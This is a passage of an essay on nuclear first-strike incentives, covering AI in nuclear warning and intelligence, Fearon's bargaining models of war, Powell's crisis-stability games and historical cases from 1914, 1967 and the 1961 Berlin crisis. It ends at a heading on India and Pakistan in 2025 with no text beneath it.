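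Whether such software helps depends on its error rates, which are hard to know. Algorithms have no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train them on simulated ones. A system could perform very well in simulations and still misread something its designers never imagined. An enemy might also hack it or feed it false signals.

Keeping a person in charge is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues that Horowitz describes, people who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it. An officer who confirms whatever the computer reports adds no independent evidence, so a 9 per cent chance of attack remains 9 per cent,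 although his superiors may believe that two sources agree.

Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest while a technology is new, when people trust it more than they should. After some disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false warning. With more experience, their trust should come closer to matching the system's reliability.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that militaries will automate recklessly. They test important systems strictly, and leaders usually want to keep control over escalation. In 2022 the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence so far for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, so his argument about vulnerable states is a prediction. Russia, his main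 example, fits it only partly. It has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, but he attributes this mostly to its weakness in conventional forces, which might lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

Automation can also let leaders avoid acting on a warning. According to most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would first detect a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass authority to fire to local commanders and launch rockets that broadcast the order. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. If it did work, Soviet leaders had less reason to fire on a doubtful alarm, since retaliation no longer depended on their own survival. But it could also have started a war by mistake if the sensors were wrong and the General Staff was out of contact for some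 other reason.

The United States seems to be in no hurry to automate nuclear decisions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reassessed their article on the subject from two years earlier. They found that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, though work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, other military operations and office work. They welcomed China's public agreement with the United States, in November 2024, that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but called it only a first step.

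That agreement covers who makes the decision, but much of the danger in a warning comes from what that person believes. Intelligence analysis affects those beliefs, and the armed forces already use AI for it.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how judging a warning can go wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept and board it, but the report was wrong about the cargo. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence, and officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin, according to Geo News' *AI-generated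 false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN's account relied on four anonymous sources.

Ten days after CNN's story, Biddle (2026) argued in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept, that the incident could have led to human extinction. He wrote that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and stressed that humans had directly supervised the software throughout. Boarding a Chinese ship by force could have caused a dangerous confrontation between two nuclear powers. But the boarding was reportedly cancelled, and the further steps to a nuclear war are Biddle's speculation.

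Vulnerable forces played no part in the incident as reported. Nobody had warned of an attack on the United States, and the Americans were trying to stop a cargo, not to destroy Chinese weapons before China could use them. The case is evidence that a confident but false report written with AI can pass through a military organisation and set forces in motion, but it is not evidence of a first-strike incentive. If the Americans had waited another day to check the report, they might have lost track of the ship, but they could still have retaliated against an attack.

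## Asking why the rivals do not settle

Most of the calculations so far assume that each leader can only attack or wait. Real rivals can also bargain, pay each other or give way. War destroys lives and wealth that both sides would rather keep, so leaders who reason well should prefer a deal to a fight. If they could always reach a deal, a first-strike incentive would be a reason to negotiate rather than attack.

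The political scientist James Fearon (1995) made this objection into a test for any rational explanation of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that such an explanation must show both why a leader might want to fight and what stops the two sides from finding an outcome that both prefer to fighting. Wohlstetter's claim that a leader might strike because waiting looked worse is incomplete by this standard, because it doesn't explain why the rival would not offer something better.

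### The range of possible deals

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. A deal gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting also causes losses of c(A) to A and c(B) to B, measured in the same units as the prize, so a loss of 0.2 is a fifth of the prize's value. War is then worth p − c(A) to A and 1 − p − c(B) to B.

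A prefers any share above p − c(A) to war. B prefers a deal to war as long as A's share is below p + c(B). Both therefore do better with any division in the range

p − c(A) < x < p + c(B)

The range of deals that both rivals prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting, so such a deal exists whenever fighting would cause them any loss.

In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for them than fighting. This is true even though each side would expect to do better by fighting than by getting nothing.

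The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thought the second assumption holds in most disputes, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. He thought that when leaders refuse such arrangements, domestic politics is a more likely reason than the nature of the prize.

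### When striking first improves the odds

Now suppose that A wins with probability p(first) if it strikes first and p(second) if B does. A will keep to a deal only if its share is at least p(first) − c(A). B wins with probability 1 − p(second) when it strikes first, so it will keep to the deal only if A's share is at most p(second) + c(B). One division can satisfy both only if

p(first) − p(second) ≤ c(A) + c(B)

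The left side is how much going first raises A's chance of winning. If this is greater than the combined costs of war, no division is stable.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first, 0.3 if it is struck first and 0.5 if both strike at once. Striking first rather than being struck first raises its chance by 0.4. If war does each side damage worth 0.15 of the prize, the combined damage is only 0.3. Each side then insists on at least 0.55 of the prize, because it expects that much from striking first (0.7 minus 0.15), and the two demands add up to more than the whole prize. If the damage to each side is 0.25, the combined damage is 0.5, and any deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 of the prize is stable.

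The table shows what each outcome is worth to either side if they have agreed on an equal split.

| | War costs each side 0.15 | War costs each side 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strike first | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Both strike at once | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Struck first | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the middle column, both sides would rather keep the deal than fight a war in which both strike, and both know it. Neither has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. But each gains 0.05 by breaking its promise if the other keeps it, and loses 0.20 by keeping its promise if the other breaks it. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would benefit from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Better information would not help, but an outside power that could punish the attacker would. In many disputes, people keep their promises because they will have to deal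 with each other again. That works poorly here because the victim of a first strike may not survive to retaliate.

If the two sides are alike and split the prize equally, Fearon's condition for a stable deal can be written using h from Schelling's game. In this case, h is how much striking first raises a side's chance of winning, divided by the cost of war. A stable deal exists when h is no more than 1. Above 1, a government in Schelling's game would attack even a rival it trusted. Striking first raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, so h is 0.2/0.15, or about 1.33, in the middle column and 0.2/0.25, or 0.8, in the right-hand column.

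A stable deal may therefore still be dangerous. With h at 0.8, the attack threshold is only 20 per cent. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would go to war if each wanted to attack only when it expected the other to, since talking should settle the matter. His argument is persuasive if each is sure that the other prefers peace, but less so if each has to guess the other's motives or if a false alarm could set off an attack.

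Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often remove every stable deal. If weapons alone could do that, he reasoned, states that had them would already have attacked each other instead of living in peace until a dispute arose. The argument is weaker when a new missile or a change in readiness has only recently made one side's forces vulnerable. Fearon thought it more plausible that these advantages make other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. In the example with costs of 0.25, A would reject an equal split if it overestimated its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points, compared with more than 25 points if striking first made no difference.

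### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons usually make deals easier to reach because they make war so destructive. The difference between p(first) and p(second) cannot exceed 1, so a stable division always exists if the combined costs of attacking are greater than the value of the prize. A nuclear war over a province could do each side damage worth many times the value of the province.

The costs in this condition are those of striking first, because each side compares the deal with attacking. A disarming strike lowers those costs and makes victory more likely, and both effects can narrow the range of stable deals. Suppose that retaliation would cost an attacker five times the value of the prize, that war has no other cost, and that striking first rather than second raises A's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.9. No deal is stable if the two sides' combined expected costs are less than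 0.8 times the value of the prize. If both sides face equal costs, each side's must be below 0.4, so each side's attack would need more than a 92 per cent chance of preventing retaliation altogether.

Few attacks on a large nuclear force would come close to that. The requirement is easier to meet when the leaders value the prize more, because it depends on the damage relative to what they hope to gain. A government that believes its survival depends on destroying the rival might accept losses that would be absurd in a quarrel over a province.

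Fearon shows that if striking first reduced the harm a state suffered in war without improving its chance of victory, the bargaining range would shrink but never disappear, so this alone would not create a commitment problem. He also considers weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring the attacker. These could make peace easier, because states that care most about surviving would find war more frightening.

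If only one side is vulnerable, the model predicts concessions rather than war. Suppose A could disarm B at a cost of 0.1 and with a 0.9 chance of winning, while any attack by B would bring devastating retaliation. A would insist on at least 0.8 of the prize, and B would do better agreeing than fighting. This holds as long as B can give A what it wants and A then leaves B alone.

### When one side is growing stronger

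A commitment problem can also lead to a preventive attack, even when striking first brings no advantage today. A state that is growing stronger could promise to treat its rival generously, but would have no reason to keep that promise later.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 each year, and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war this year would give B a 60 per cent chance of winning the prize for good, but fighting it would reduce B's payoff by 2. From next year, B's chance of winning would be only 40 per cent.

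War now is worth 6 − 2, or 4, to B. To prevent it, A could give B the entire prize this year. But from next year A could demand 0.8 of the prize each year, because B would do no better by fighting. That would leave B with 0.2 a year, worth 1.8 in total over all the later years. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.8 to B, so B attacks.

Both would do better than by fighting if A could bind itself to give B 0.45 every year, which would be worth 4.5 to B and 5.5 to A. If war costs A 2, as it does B, A can expect only 2 from fighting this year. Fearon points out that B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it fears a later attack.

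B's attack is rational only because A cannot limit its own future strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may be better off giving up some of its new power to avoid being attacked. By this reasoning, a state developing missiles that could destroy its rival's silos might be safer if it built fewer of them.

### Backing down in a crisis

If a crisis begins before the two sides have agreed on a deal, each can back down as well as attack or wait. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) examined games that remain completely stable even though striking first has advantages. He concluded that the usual reasoning gives too much weight to those advantages, which are only one of several factors that determine whether a crisis is stable.

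Adding a third choice to Schelling's game shows how this can happen. Let peace be worth 1 and backing down b, and suppose that backing down is certain to end the danger. As before, P is the probability that the rival will attack. Attacking is better than waiting only if P is above 1 − h, and it is then worth (1 − P)h, which can be no more than h². A leader will therefore attack out of fear only if

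P > 1 − h and (1 − P)h > b

Both conditions can hold only if b is less than h². If h is 0.8, for example, a leader who values backing down at more than 0.64 will never strike first, however frightened he is. His rival can work this out, so it has no attack to fear and, as long as it prefers peace to a successful surprise attack, no reason to launch one. Neither side strikes, although the first-strike advantage, 2h, is still 1.6.

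If backing down is worth only 0.3, the first-strike advantage can lead to war. A leader who sees a 40 per cent chance that his rival will attack gets 0.28 by waiting, 0.30 by backing down and 0.48 by attacking. He would also attack in Schelling's original game, but that game has no option to back down, so he would attack even if backing down were worth 0.6.

Backing down offers less protection against war when forces are more vulnerable. If h is 0.1, backing down has to be worth only 0.01 to be better than striking, so almost any way out is enough. If h is 0.9, it has to be worth 0.81, nearly as much as peace. Vulnerable forces therefore make war more likely in a dispute where giving way would be painful.

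Fearon reads Powell as denying that a reciprocal fear of surprise attack can arise between rational adversaries. This contradicts Schelling less than it seems to, because each side in Schelling's analysis worries that the other will attack irrationally, as O'Neill (1990) points out in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*. Without that chance of irrational attack, Schelling's all-or-nothing model is also peaceful whenever h is below 1. Where the chance is high, backing down helps only if it makes such an attack less likely. In the last example, if backing down left the 40 per cent risk unchanged, even a concession worth 0.85 in peace would be worth only 0.19 on average, so the leader would still attack.

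In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of a later book, Powell describes a large class of games between two superpowers in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero, despite significant first-strike advantages. He then extends the analysis to M superpowers and finds that the crisis is completely stable if the likelihood of war needed to justify a first strike is higher than (M − 1)/M. This threshold is about 67 per cent for three powers and 80 per cent for five.

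A simple case suggests where the fraction comes from. If one of three powers were certain to strike first, and each was equally likely to do so, each would face a two in three chance that one of its rivals would strike first. If that chance is too low to justify an attack, none of them has a reason to attack. With more powers, each has more rivals to fear, so their forces need to be more secure to give the same assurance.

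Backing down also has disadvantages that these figures don't include. A concession may put the rival in a stronger position to demand more. Fearon suggests that this is partly why Finland refused in 1939 to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there. A leader with a few minutes' warning may also have no time to offer a concession, let alone find out whether the other side has accepted it.

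A state known to prefer backing down may also face more challenges. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of disputed territory, making war more damaging can make it more likely, because each side expects the other to concede more to avoid it. Both may then move into the same territory at once, after which neither can retreat. The prospect of a more damaging war widens Fearon's range of deals, but it can also encourage each side to gamble on getting the best deal in that range.

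Governments may even want their rivals to fear a first strike. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, models counterforce as a way to convince an adversary that there is some chance of an attack as a last resort. Counterforce weapons can be useful in bargaining even if a government could not be confident that an attack with them would succeed. A government that values this leverage may be reluctant to give it up for the sake of stability.

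### Strength that a state cannot reveal

Even when both sides would keep a deal, bargaining can fail because each has private information, or knowledge the other lacks. In Fearon's $100 example, if each side is sure it will win, each thinks war is worth $80, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon argued that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so such a disagreement must come from private information. Both sides would gain by sharing what they know, but each also has a reason to mislead the other.

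A state usually wants to seem stronger and more willing to fight than it is, so a rival learns little from its threats. Suppose p is 0.5, war costs A 0.1, and A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A can demand 0.6 of the prize, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is 0.4. The larger demand gives A equal chances of getting 0.9 and of fighting a war worth 0.4, for an average of 0.65. A therefore does better by running a 50 per cent risk of war. B could say that its cost was low, but it would say so even if its cost were high.

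To be believed, B would have to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its forces. But mobilisation can create a risk of war, particularly when the other side might mistake it for preparation for a first strike.

A state may have the opposite problem of being stronger than its rival believes but unable to prove it safely. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A would have a 70 per cent chance of beating B's known forces, but B's hidden missiles reduce this to 30 per cent as long as A doesn't know where they are.

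With its missiles hidden, B can expect 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6, from war. If it shows them to A, and A can then destroy them, its expected payoff from war falls to 0.2. B would be showing them to get a better offer, but A would then have no reason to offer it more than 0.2.

If B stays silent, A has to guess whether B has a hidden force. A can offer B 0.6 of the prize and keep 0.4, or offer 0.2 and keep 0.8 if B accepts. If B has a hidden force, it will refuse the lower offer, and A will get only 0.2 from the war. The lower offer is still better for A if it thinks the chance of a hidden force is less than two in three. Both sides can therefore reason correctly and still end up at war, even though both would have preferred a settlement that gave B 0.65 of the prize.

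This dilemma depends on vulnerability as well as secrecy. If B's missiles would survive even after A learned about them, B could reveal them and get a better deal. A submarine fleet comes close to meeting this condition, because its owner can prove that the fleet exists without showing where each boat is. A few missiles on trucks are harder to reveal safely if proof of them would help an attacker find them.

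Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more than Russia did about the largely untested Japanese army. Telling the Russians that Japan's chances were better than they thought would not have convinced them, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. Fearon concluded that a state may have to choose between using what it knows to bargain and saving it for a first strike.

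The case fits the argument well, but private information about strength may not be a common cause of war. If it were, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when a rival refuses to give way, since the refusal suggests hidden strength. Fearon did not know of a single clear case in which leaders had reasoned like this in an international crisis. They often revised their view of how willing the rival was to fight, but this would not tell them whether it had a force they had failed to find. Similar problems could affect bargains with AI systems, whose abilities are hard to measure, as Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

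## Checking the argument against past crises and wars

If the argument is right, a leader strikes first when doing so would greatly reduce the harm of a war and an attack seems likely enough to pass the threshold. Neither vulnerable forces nor fear of an attack should be enough on its own to start a war. The strongest evidence against the argument would be a leader who expected an attack within days, believed that striking first would blunt it, saw no tolerable way to back down, and still waited. Testing the argument requires records of what leaders believed at the time, because a war that looks preemptive from outside may have had other causes.

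### How rare preemptive wars are

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. This left out wars fought for gain and preventive wars against a more distant threat. Among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in a standard data set, he found only three preemptive ones: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

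Reiter's three cases may not all test Wohlstetter's argument, because Reiter's definition requires fear of attack but not vulnerable forces. In 1950, Chinese leaders feared that the American-led army advancing through North Korea would go on to threaten China. They had reasons to fight early, while they could still save their North Korean ally, but they were not trying to disarm the United States or protect their own army from a disarming strike.

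Reiter thought preemption was rare largely because it is politically damaging. A state that fires first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' support. Israel faced this choice on the morning of 6 October 1973, when its government learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff wanted to strike first with the air force. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused because she expected to need American help and doubted it would come if Israel had started the war. In Schelling's table, the risk of losing such support lowers the value of striking alone and so raises the attack threshold.

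Leaders may also think it wrong to start a war. The United States did not launch a preventive war against the Soviet Union while it was the only country with the atomic bomb. According to a Department of Defense study of the history of preemption, the most important of several explanations was probably a strong moral aversion to initiating war.

Reiter's count shows that few wars are preemptive, but the argument is about how dangerous certain crises are. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were 1,286 crises over the period and only six combined vulnerable forces with a strong expectation of attack. If half of those six led to war, and 5 per cent of the other 1,280 did, there would be 67 wars, three of them preemptive. Those totals match Reiter's, yet the six crises would have been ten times as likely as the others to end in war.

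We should expect few dangerous crises, because governments try to repair weaknesses they notice in their forces that could tempt an attacker, and try to get out of crises they see heading towards a first strike. One documented repair is the US Air Force's decision to keep its bombers at home, soon after the RAND study of its bases. The cases that remain are therefore biased towards states that overlooked the danger or could not fix it in time. But this explanation could fit any absence of war, so it deserves weight only where records show that leaders changed their forces or policy because they feared a first strike. The sample is also biased the other way, because governments that attack have good reason to claim they were about to be attacked.

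### July 1914

In 1914 moving first was an advantage because each army needed days or weeks to call up its reserves and take them to the frontier by rail, not because any army could destroy another in its barracks. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, and then turn east. Each day that Russia mobilised before Germany shortened that time. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège, a railway junction, within days of mobilising.

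On 30 July 1914, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilisation. Sazonov argued that war was unavoidable and that delay would leave Russia unprepared. Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilising, declared war on 1 August and invaded Belgium three days later. The sequence resembles Schelling's burglary, with each side acting because it expected the other to.

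Historians disagree about how much of the war this explains. Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argued that leaders greatly exaggerated the advantages of attacking and hurried as a result. Marc Trachtenberg (1991), in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, replied that the politicians had not lost control to their generals' timetables. In his account, they understood that Russian general mobilisation would bring war, and Russia ordered it after concluding that war was coming anyway. This counts more against the idea of an accidental war than against the rational argument, because a leader who thinks war is certain has a P close to 1, and even a small advantage from moving first is a reason to move. But it also means that the main cause was whatever convinced Sazonov that war was certain, above all Austria's determination to crush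 Serbia and Germany's support for it.

Germany's motive was partly preventive. Russia was enlarging its army and expected to finish in 1917. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer think German leaders wanted a war, or at least welcomed the risk of one, for such reasons. If they are right, 1914 is better evidence for Fearon's account of a declining state than for the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

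Both sides also delayed military steps for political reasons. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, held back German mobilisation until Russia had moved, so that Russia would get the blame. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the frontier to reassure Britain. These delays support Reiter's view that fear of political damage restrains even governments in a hurry. Speed also brought less advantage than expected. German troops took Liège and crossed Belgium, but the French and British stopped them at the Marne in September, and Russia invaded East Prussia sooner than the Germans had planned for.

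### June 1967

The Israeli attack on Egypt is the closest match to Wohlstetter's duel. Egypt had about 400 combat aircraft, many of them parked in the open. Israel had about 200, on a handful of airfields that Egyptian bombers could reach within minutes. Whichever air force struck first could hope to destroy the other on the ground. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel sent almost its whole air force, keeping about a dozen fighters for defence, and timed the attack for just after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed. By the end of the day Egypt had lost around 300 aircraft and Israel fewer than 20, and Israel went on to win the war in six days.

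By then, many Israelis feared an attack. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai in mid-May, expelled the United Nations force there, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and signed a defence pact with Jordan. Israel had called up its reserves, which took so many people from their jobs that it could not wait for long. Schelling described this trap, in which a state strikes because its readiness is about to fade.

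It is much less clear whether an Egyptian attack was imminent. American intelligence saw no sign of one and expected Israel to win quickly whoever struck first. Menachem Begin, a minister in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations in Sinai did not prove that Egypt was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack. Israeli leaders also wanted to reopen the straits, and they feared that accepting the blockade would encourage a stronger Arab coalition to attack later, which is a preventive motive. Vulnerable aircraft explain how and when Israel attacked better than they explain why it went to war.

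Egypt's conduct is harder to fit to the argument. President Nasser said after the war that he had told his commanders on 2 June to expect an Israeli attack within three days. If so, he waited despite having a vulnerable air force and a high estimate of P. He feared that the United States would intervene if Egypt fired first, and his commanders expected a surprise attack to destroy only a modest part of the air force. These beliefs may explain his decision, since they could have made waiting the better choice. Vulnerability gives a leader a reason to strike first only if he knows about it, and Nasser apparently did not.

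### The missile gap

At the end of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter forecast that deterring general war in both the early and late 1960s would be "hard at best". Many Americans at the time feared a "missile gap", a period in which the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

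American estimates of the Soviet force fell quickly once Kennedy took office. The forecasts from 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last figure comes from a national intelligence estimate of September 1961, which the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces in its historical series.

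| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile launchers, 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| Official estimate, mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |

Just before the last revision, estimates within the intelligence agencies still ranged from "a few" Soviet launchers to 125, according to a memo in the State Department's records. Historians now think the true number was about four. The United States had more than a hundred land-based and submarine-launched missiles and a much larger bomber force than the Soviet Union. Carl Kaysen, an economist on Kennedy's White House staff, said in a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the missile gap had turned out to have "the other sign", meaning that it favored the United States.

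Wohlstetter had criticised the phrase before anyone knew this. In comments on Kennedy's speeches from about 1960, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, he called "gap" too cheerful because it implied solid ground on the other side, whereas he expected the problem to last. He also objected again to comparing forces before an attack instead of asking what would survive one.

So the collapse of the missile gap counts against his forecast but does not refute his reasoning. In the same comments he accepted that the Soviet missile force was growing faster than the American one. The Eisenhower administration had denied that there would be any "deterrence gap", and he called its logic sound but its facts wrong. Its facts were closer to the truth than his. Even 25 Soviet missiles, each with an even chance of destroying a bomber base, would on average have destroyed only 12 or 13 of several dozen bases,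 and they could not have hit submarines at sea.

Wohlstetter was right that American bombers were easy targets, but he expected the Soviet Union to be able to hit them sooner than it could. His warning helped reduce the danger by prompting the United States to put more bombers on alert and hurry its Polaris submarines into service. However, those reforms do not explain why the Soviet Union had built so few missiles.

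### Berlin, 1961

Once American officials knew how small the Soviet force was, some asked whether it could be destroyed. In June 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had threatened to hand control of the routes into West Berlin to East Germany by the end of the year. Western forces in the city were too small to hold it. American plans called for ground attacks of increasing size to reopen the routes and, if those failed, for nuclear war.

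In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) objected to the only plan the United States had for that war, which was to launch its full force. The attack was expected to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population, as well as many people in China and eastern Europe. Kaysen questioned whether this was an appropriate next step after Soviet troops had driven back three Western divisions. The attack was also so large that the Soviet Union would almost certainly detect it and fire back.

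Kaysen's alternative was a small surprise raid on 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields that Soviet bombers would need to use on the way to the United States, and two points at each of eight suspected missile sites. The 62 points at the bomber bases and missile sites had to be hit within about 15 minutes. Forty-one bombers could cover them, because 21 of the points lay close to another one. To allow for losing a quarter on the way, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace at low altitude, spread out to avoid radar. Kaysen thought the first raid might kill between 500,000 and a million people. The United States would hold back most of its force and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities would be safe if American cities were.

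The expected hit rate in the existing plan suggests how risky this was. On average, an aim point had an 87 per cent chance of being hit by at least one weapon. At that rate, about two of the 16 missile aim points would be missed. If each hit or miss was independent, the chance of hitting all 16 would be about 11 per cent. Kaysen's raid would have used fewer weapons per target, making it less reliable, but it might also have met less resistance.

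A missile that escaped attack might not have been fired. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reports that Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch. The answer was up to three hours if the crews were on routine standby and the missiles unfueled, but five to ten minutes if everything was ready. A second wave of aircraft might have reached missiles on routine standby in time, but not missiles that were ready to launch. Kaysen said in 1986 that it was hard to know whether the missiles were being readied.

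In September, Kennedy asked his generals a series of questions about a limited first strike. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and missiles, doubted the new low estimates and thought there was a risk of a Soviet surprise attack. He advised striking first if nuclear war was inevitable, once the main Soviet weapons had been located. The brief record of the meeting includes no comment from Kennedy on this advice. In October, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the existing plan. He also wanted more flexible options, but argued that the need to quickly use forces that could not survive an attack limited what the United States could do. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, while he and Kennedy were exchanging private letters.

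Power advised preemption, while Kaysen's plan was for a ground war in Europe that the United States was losing, one of the situations in which Wohlstetter thought waiting might look worse than striking. There may also have been a preventive motive. The American Prospect (1994) asked whether the military had planned a first strike for 1963, citing a study presented to Kennedy in July 1961, when the American lead in missiles was growing. The study assumed a surprise attack late in 1963, but historians dispute whether it was a proposal or one of the military's regular estimates of the results of a war.

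Accounts also differ on how seriously the White House took the idea. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the administration "strongly considered" a first strike. Burr writes that Kennedy and his staff considered it briefly and that Kennedy was more interested in avoiding nuclear war altogether. Burr's account fits the documents better, since they contain questions and studies but no order to prepare the raid. Kaysen insisted that he and Harry Rowen, Wohlstetter's former co-author, wanted to see what such a plan would look like but did not think carrying it out was a good idea. Colleagues who objected at the time thought that drawing up a plan was a step towards using it. Kaysen replied that having only a plan for an enormous attack might make such an attack more likely.

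This restraint is consistent with the threshold argument. Kaysen estimated that 5 to 13 million people would die if only a few megatons reached American cities. Official planners expected at least 16 million American casualties in a war fought under the existing plan. If Kaysen's figures represent the losses from striking first and the planners' figure the losses from being struck, Ellsberg's formula gives a critical risk of 31 to 81 per cent. If being struck would have killed 60 million people, the range falls to 8 to 22 per cent. Nobody in these records put the chance of a Soviet attack that high. By October the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, was saying publicly that such an attack would be self-destructive and that the Soviet Union would not provoke a major nuclear war.

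The Soviet Union had the more vulnerable force, but it did not strike either. It could not have disarmed the United States, so an attack would have brought enormous retaliation and done little to limit the damage. Schwarz writes that American superiority and the Jupiter missiles in Turkey led Moscow to suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, at least partly to correct this weakness. That supports the view that states fix their vulnerabilities before anyone attacks them. It also shows that fixing them can be dangerous, since the deployment led to the worst crisis of the Cold War.

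### Whether a few surviving weapons are enough

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, offered a simpler explanation for restraint. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that a small nuclear force deters attack because no attacker can be sure of destroying all of it, and a few surviving warheads could do more damage than any victory would be worth. McGeorge Bundy, Kaysen's superior in the White House, had made a similar point in a 1969 article, *To Cap the Volcano*. He wrote that a decision that would bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities would be recognised in advance as a catastrophic blunder.

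General Gallois had said much the same in 1958. But Wohlstetter argued that Gallois's example of a small force had some 400 underground launch sites, and that Gallois overstated how many missiles an attacker would need to destroy them.

Waltz's view is very plausible when the alternative to attacking is peace, but less so when the alternative is being struck by the rival's whole force. Waltz could answer that this situation should not arise, because if both sides know that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, neither expects to be attacked and P stays close to zero. That answer holds as long as neither side fears an irrational or mistaken attack, which is the fear Schelling started from.

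The best available test is 1961, when the Soviet intercontinental force was tiny and the United States had drawn up a plan against it. Kennedy did not attack, which is what Waltz would expect. But the threshold argument predicts the same result, because nobody thought a Soviet attack was imminent, so the case doesn't support one view over the other. American planners also faced many other Soviet weapons. The September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had a substantial force of medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, and Kaysen counted some 400 medium bombers.

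The documents weaken the strongest version of Waltz's claim, that any real chance of retaliation is enough to deter a first strike. Kaysen knew that a few bombs on New York and Chicago could kill millions of Americans, but he still thought a first strike was worth planning for because he was comparing it with the far larger war in the existing plan. Power also recommended striking first if war was inevitable. We don't know what Kennedy would have done if Western troops had been losing in Germany.

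### India and Pakistan, May 2025

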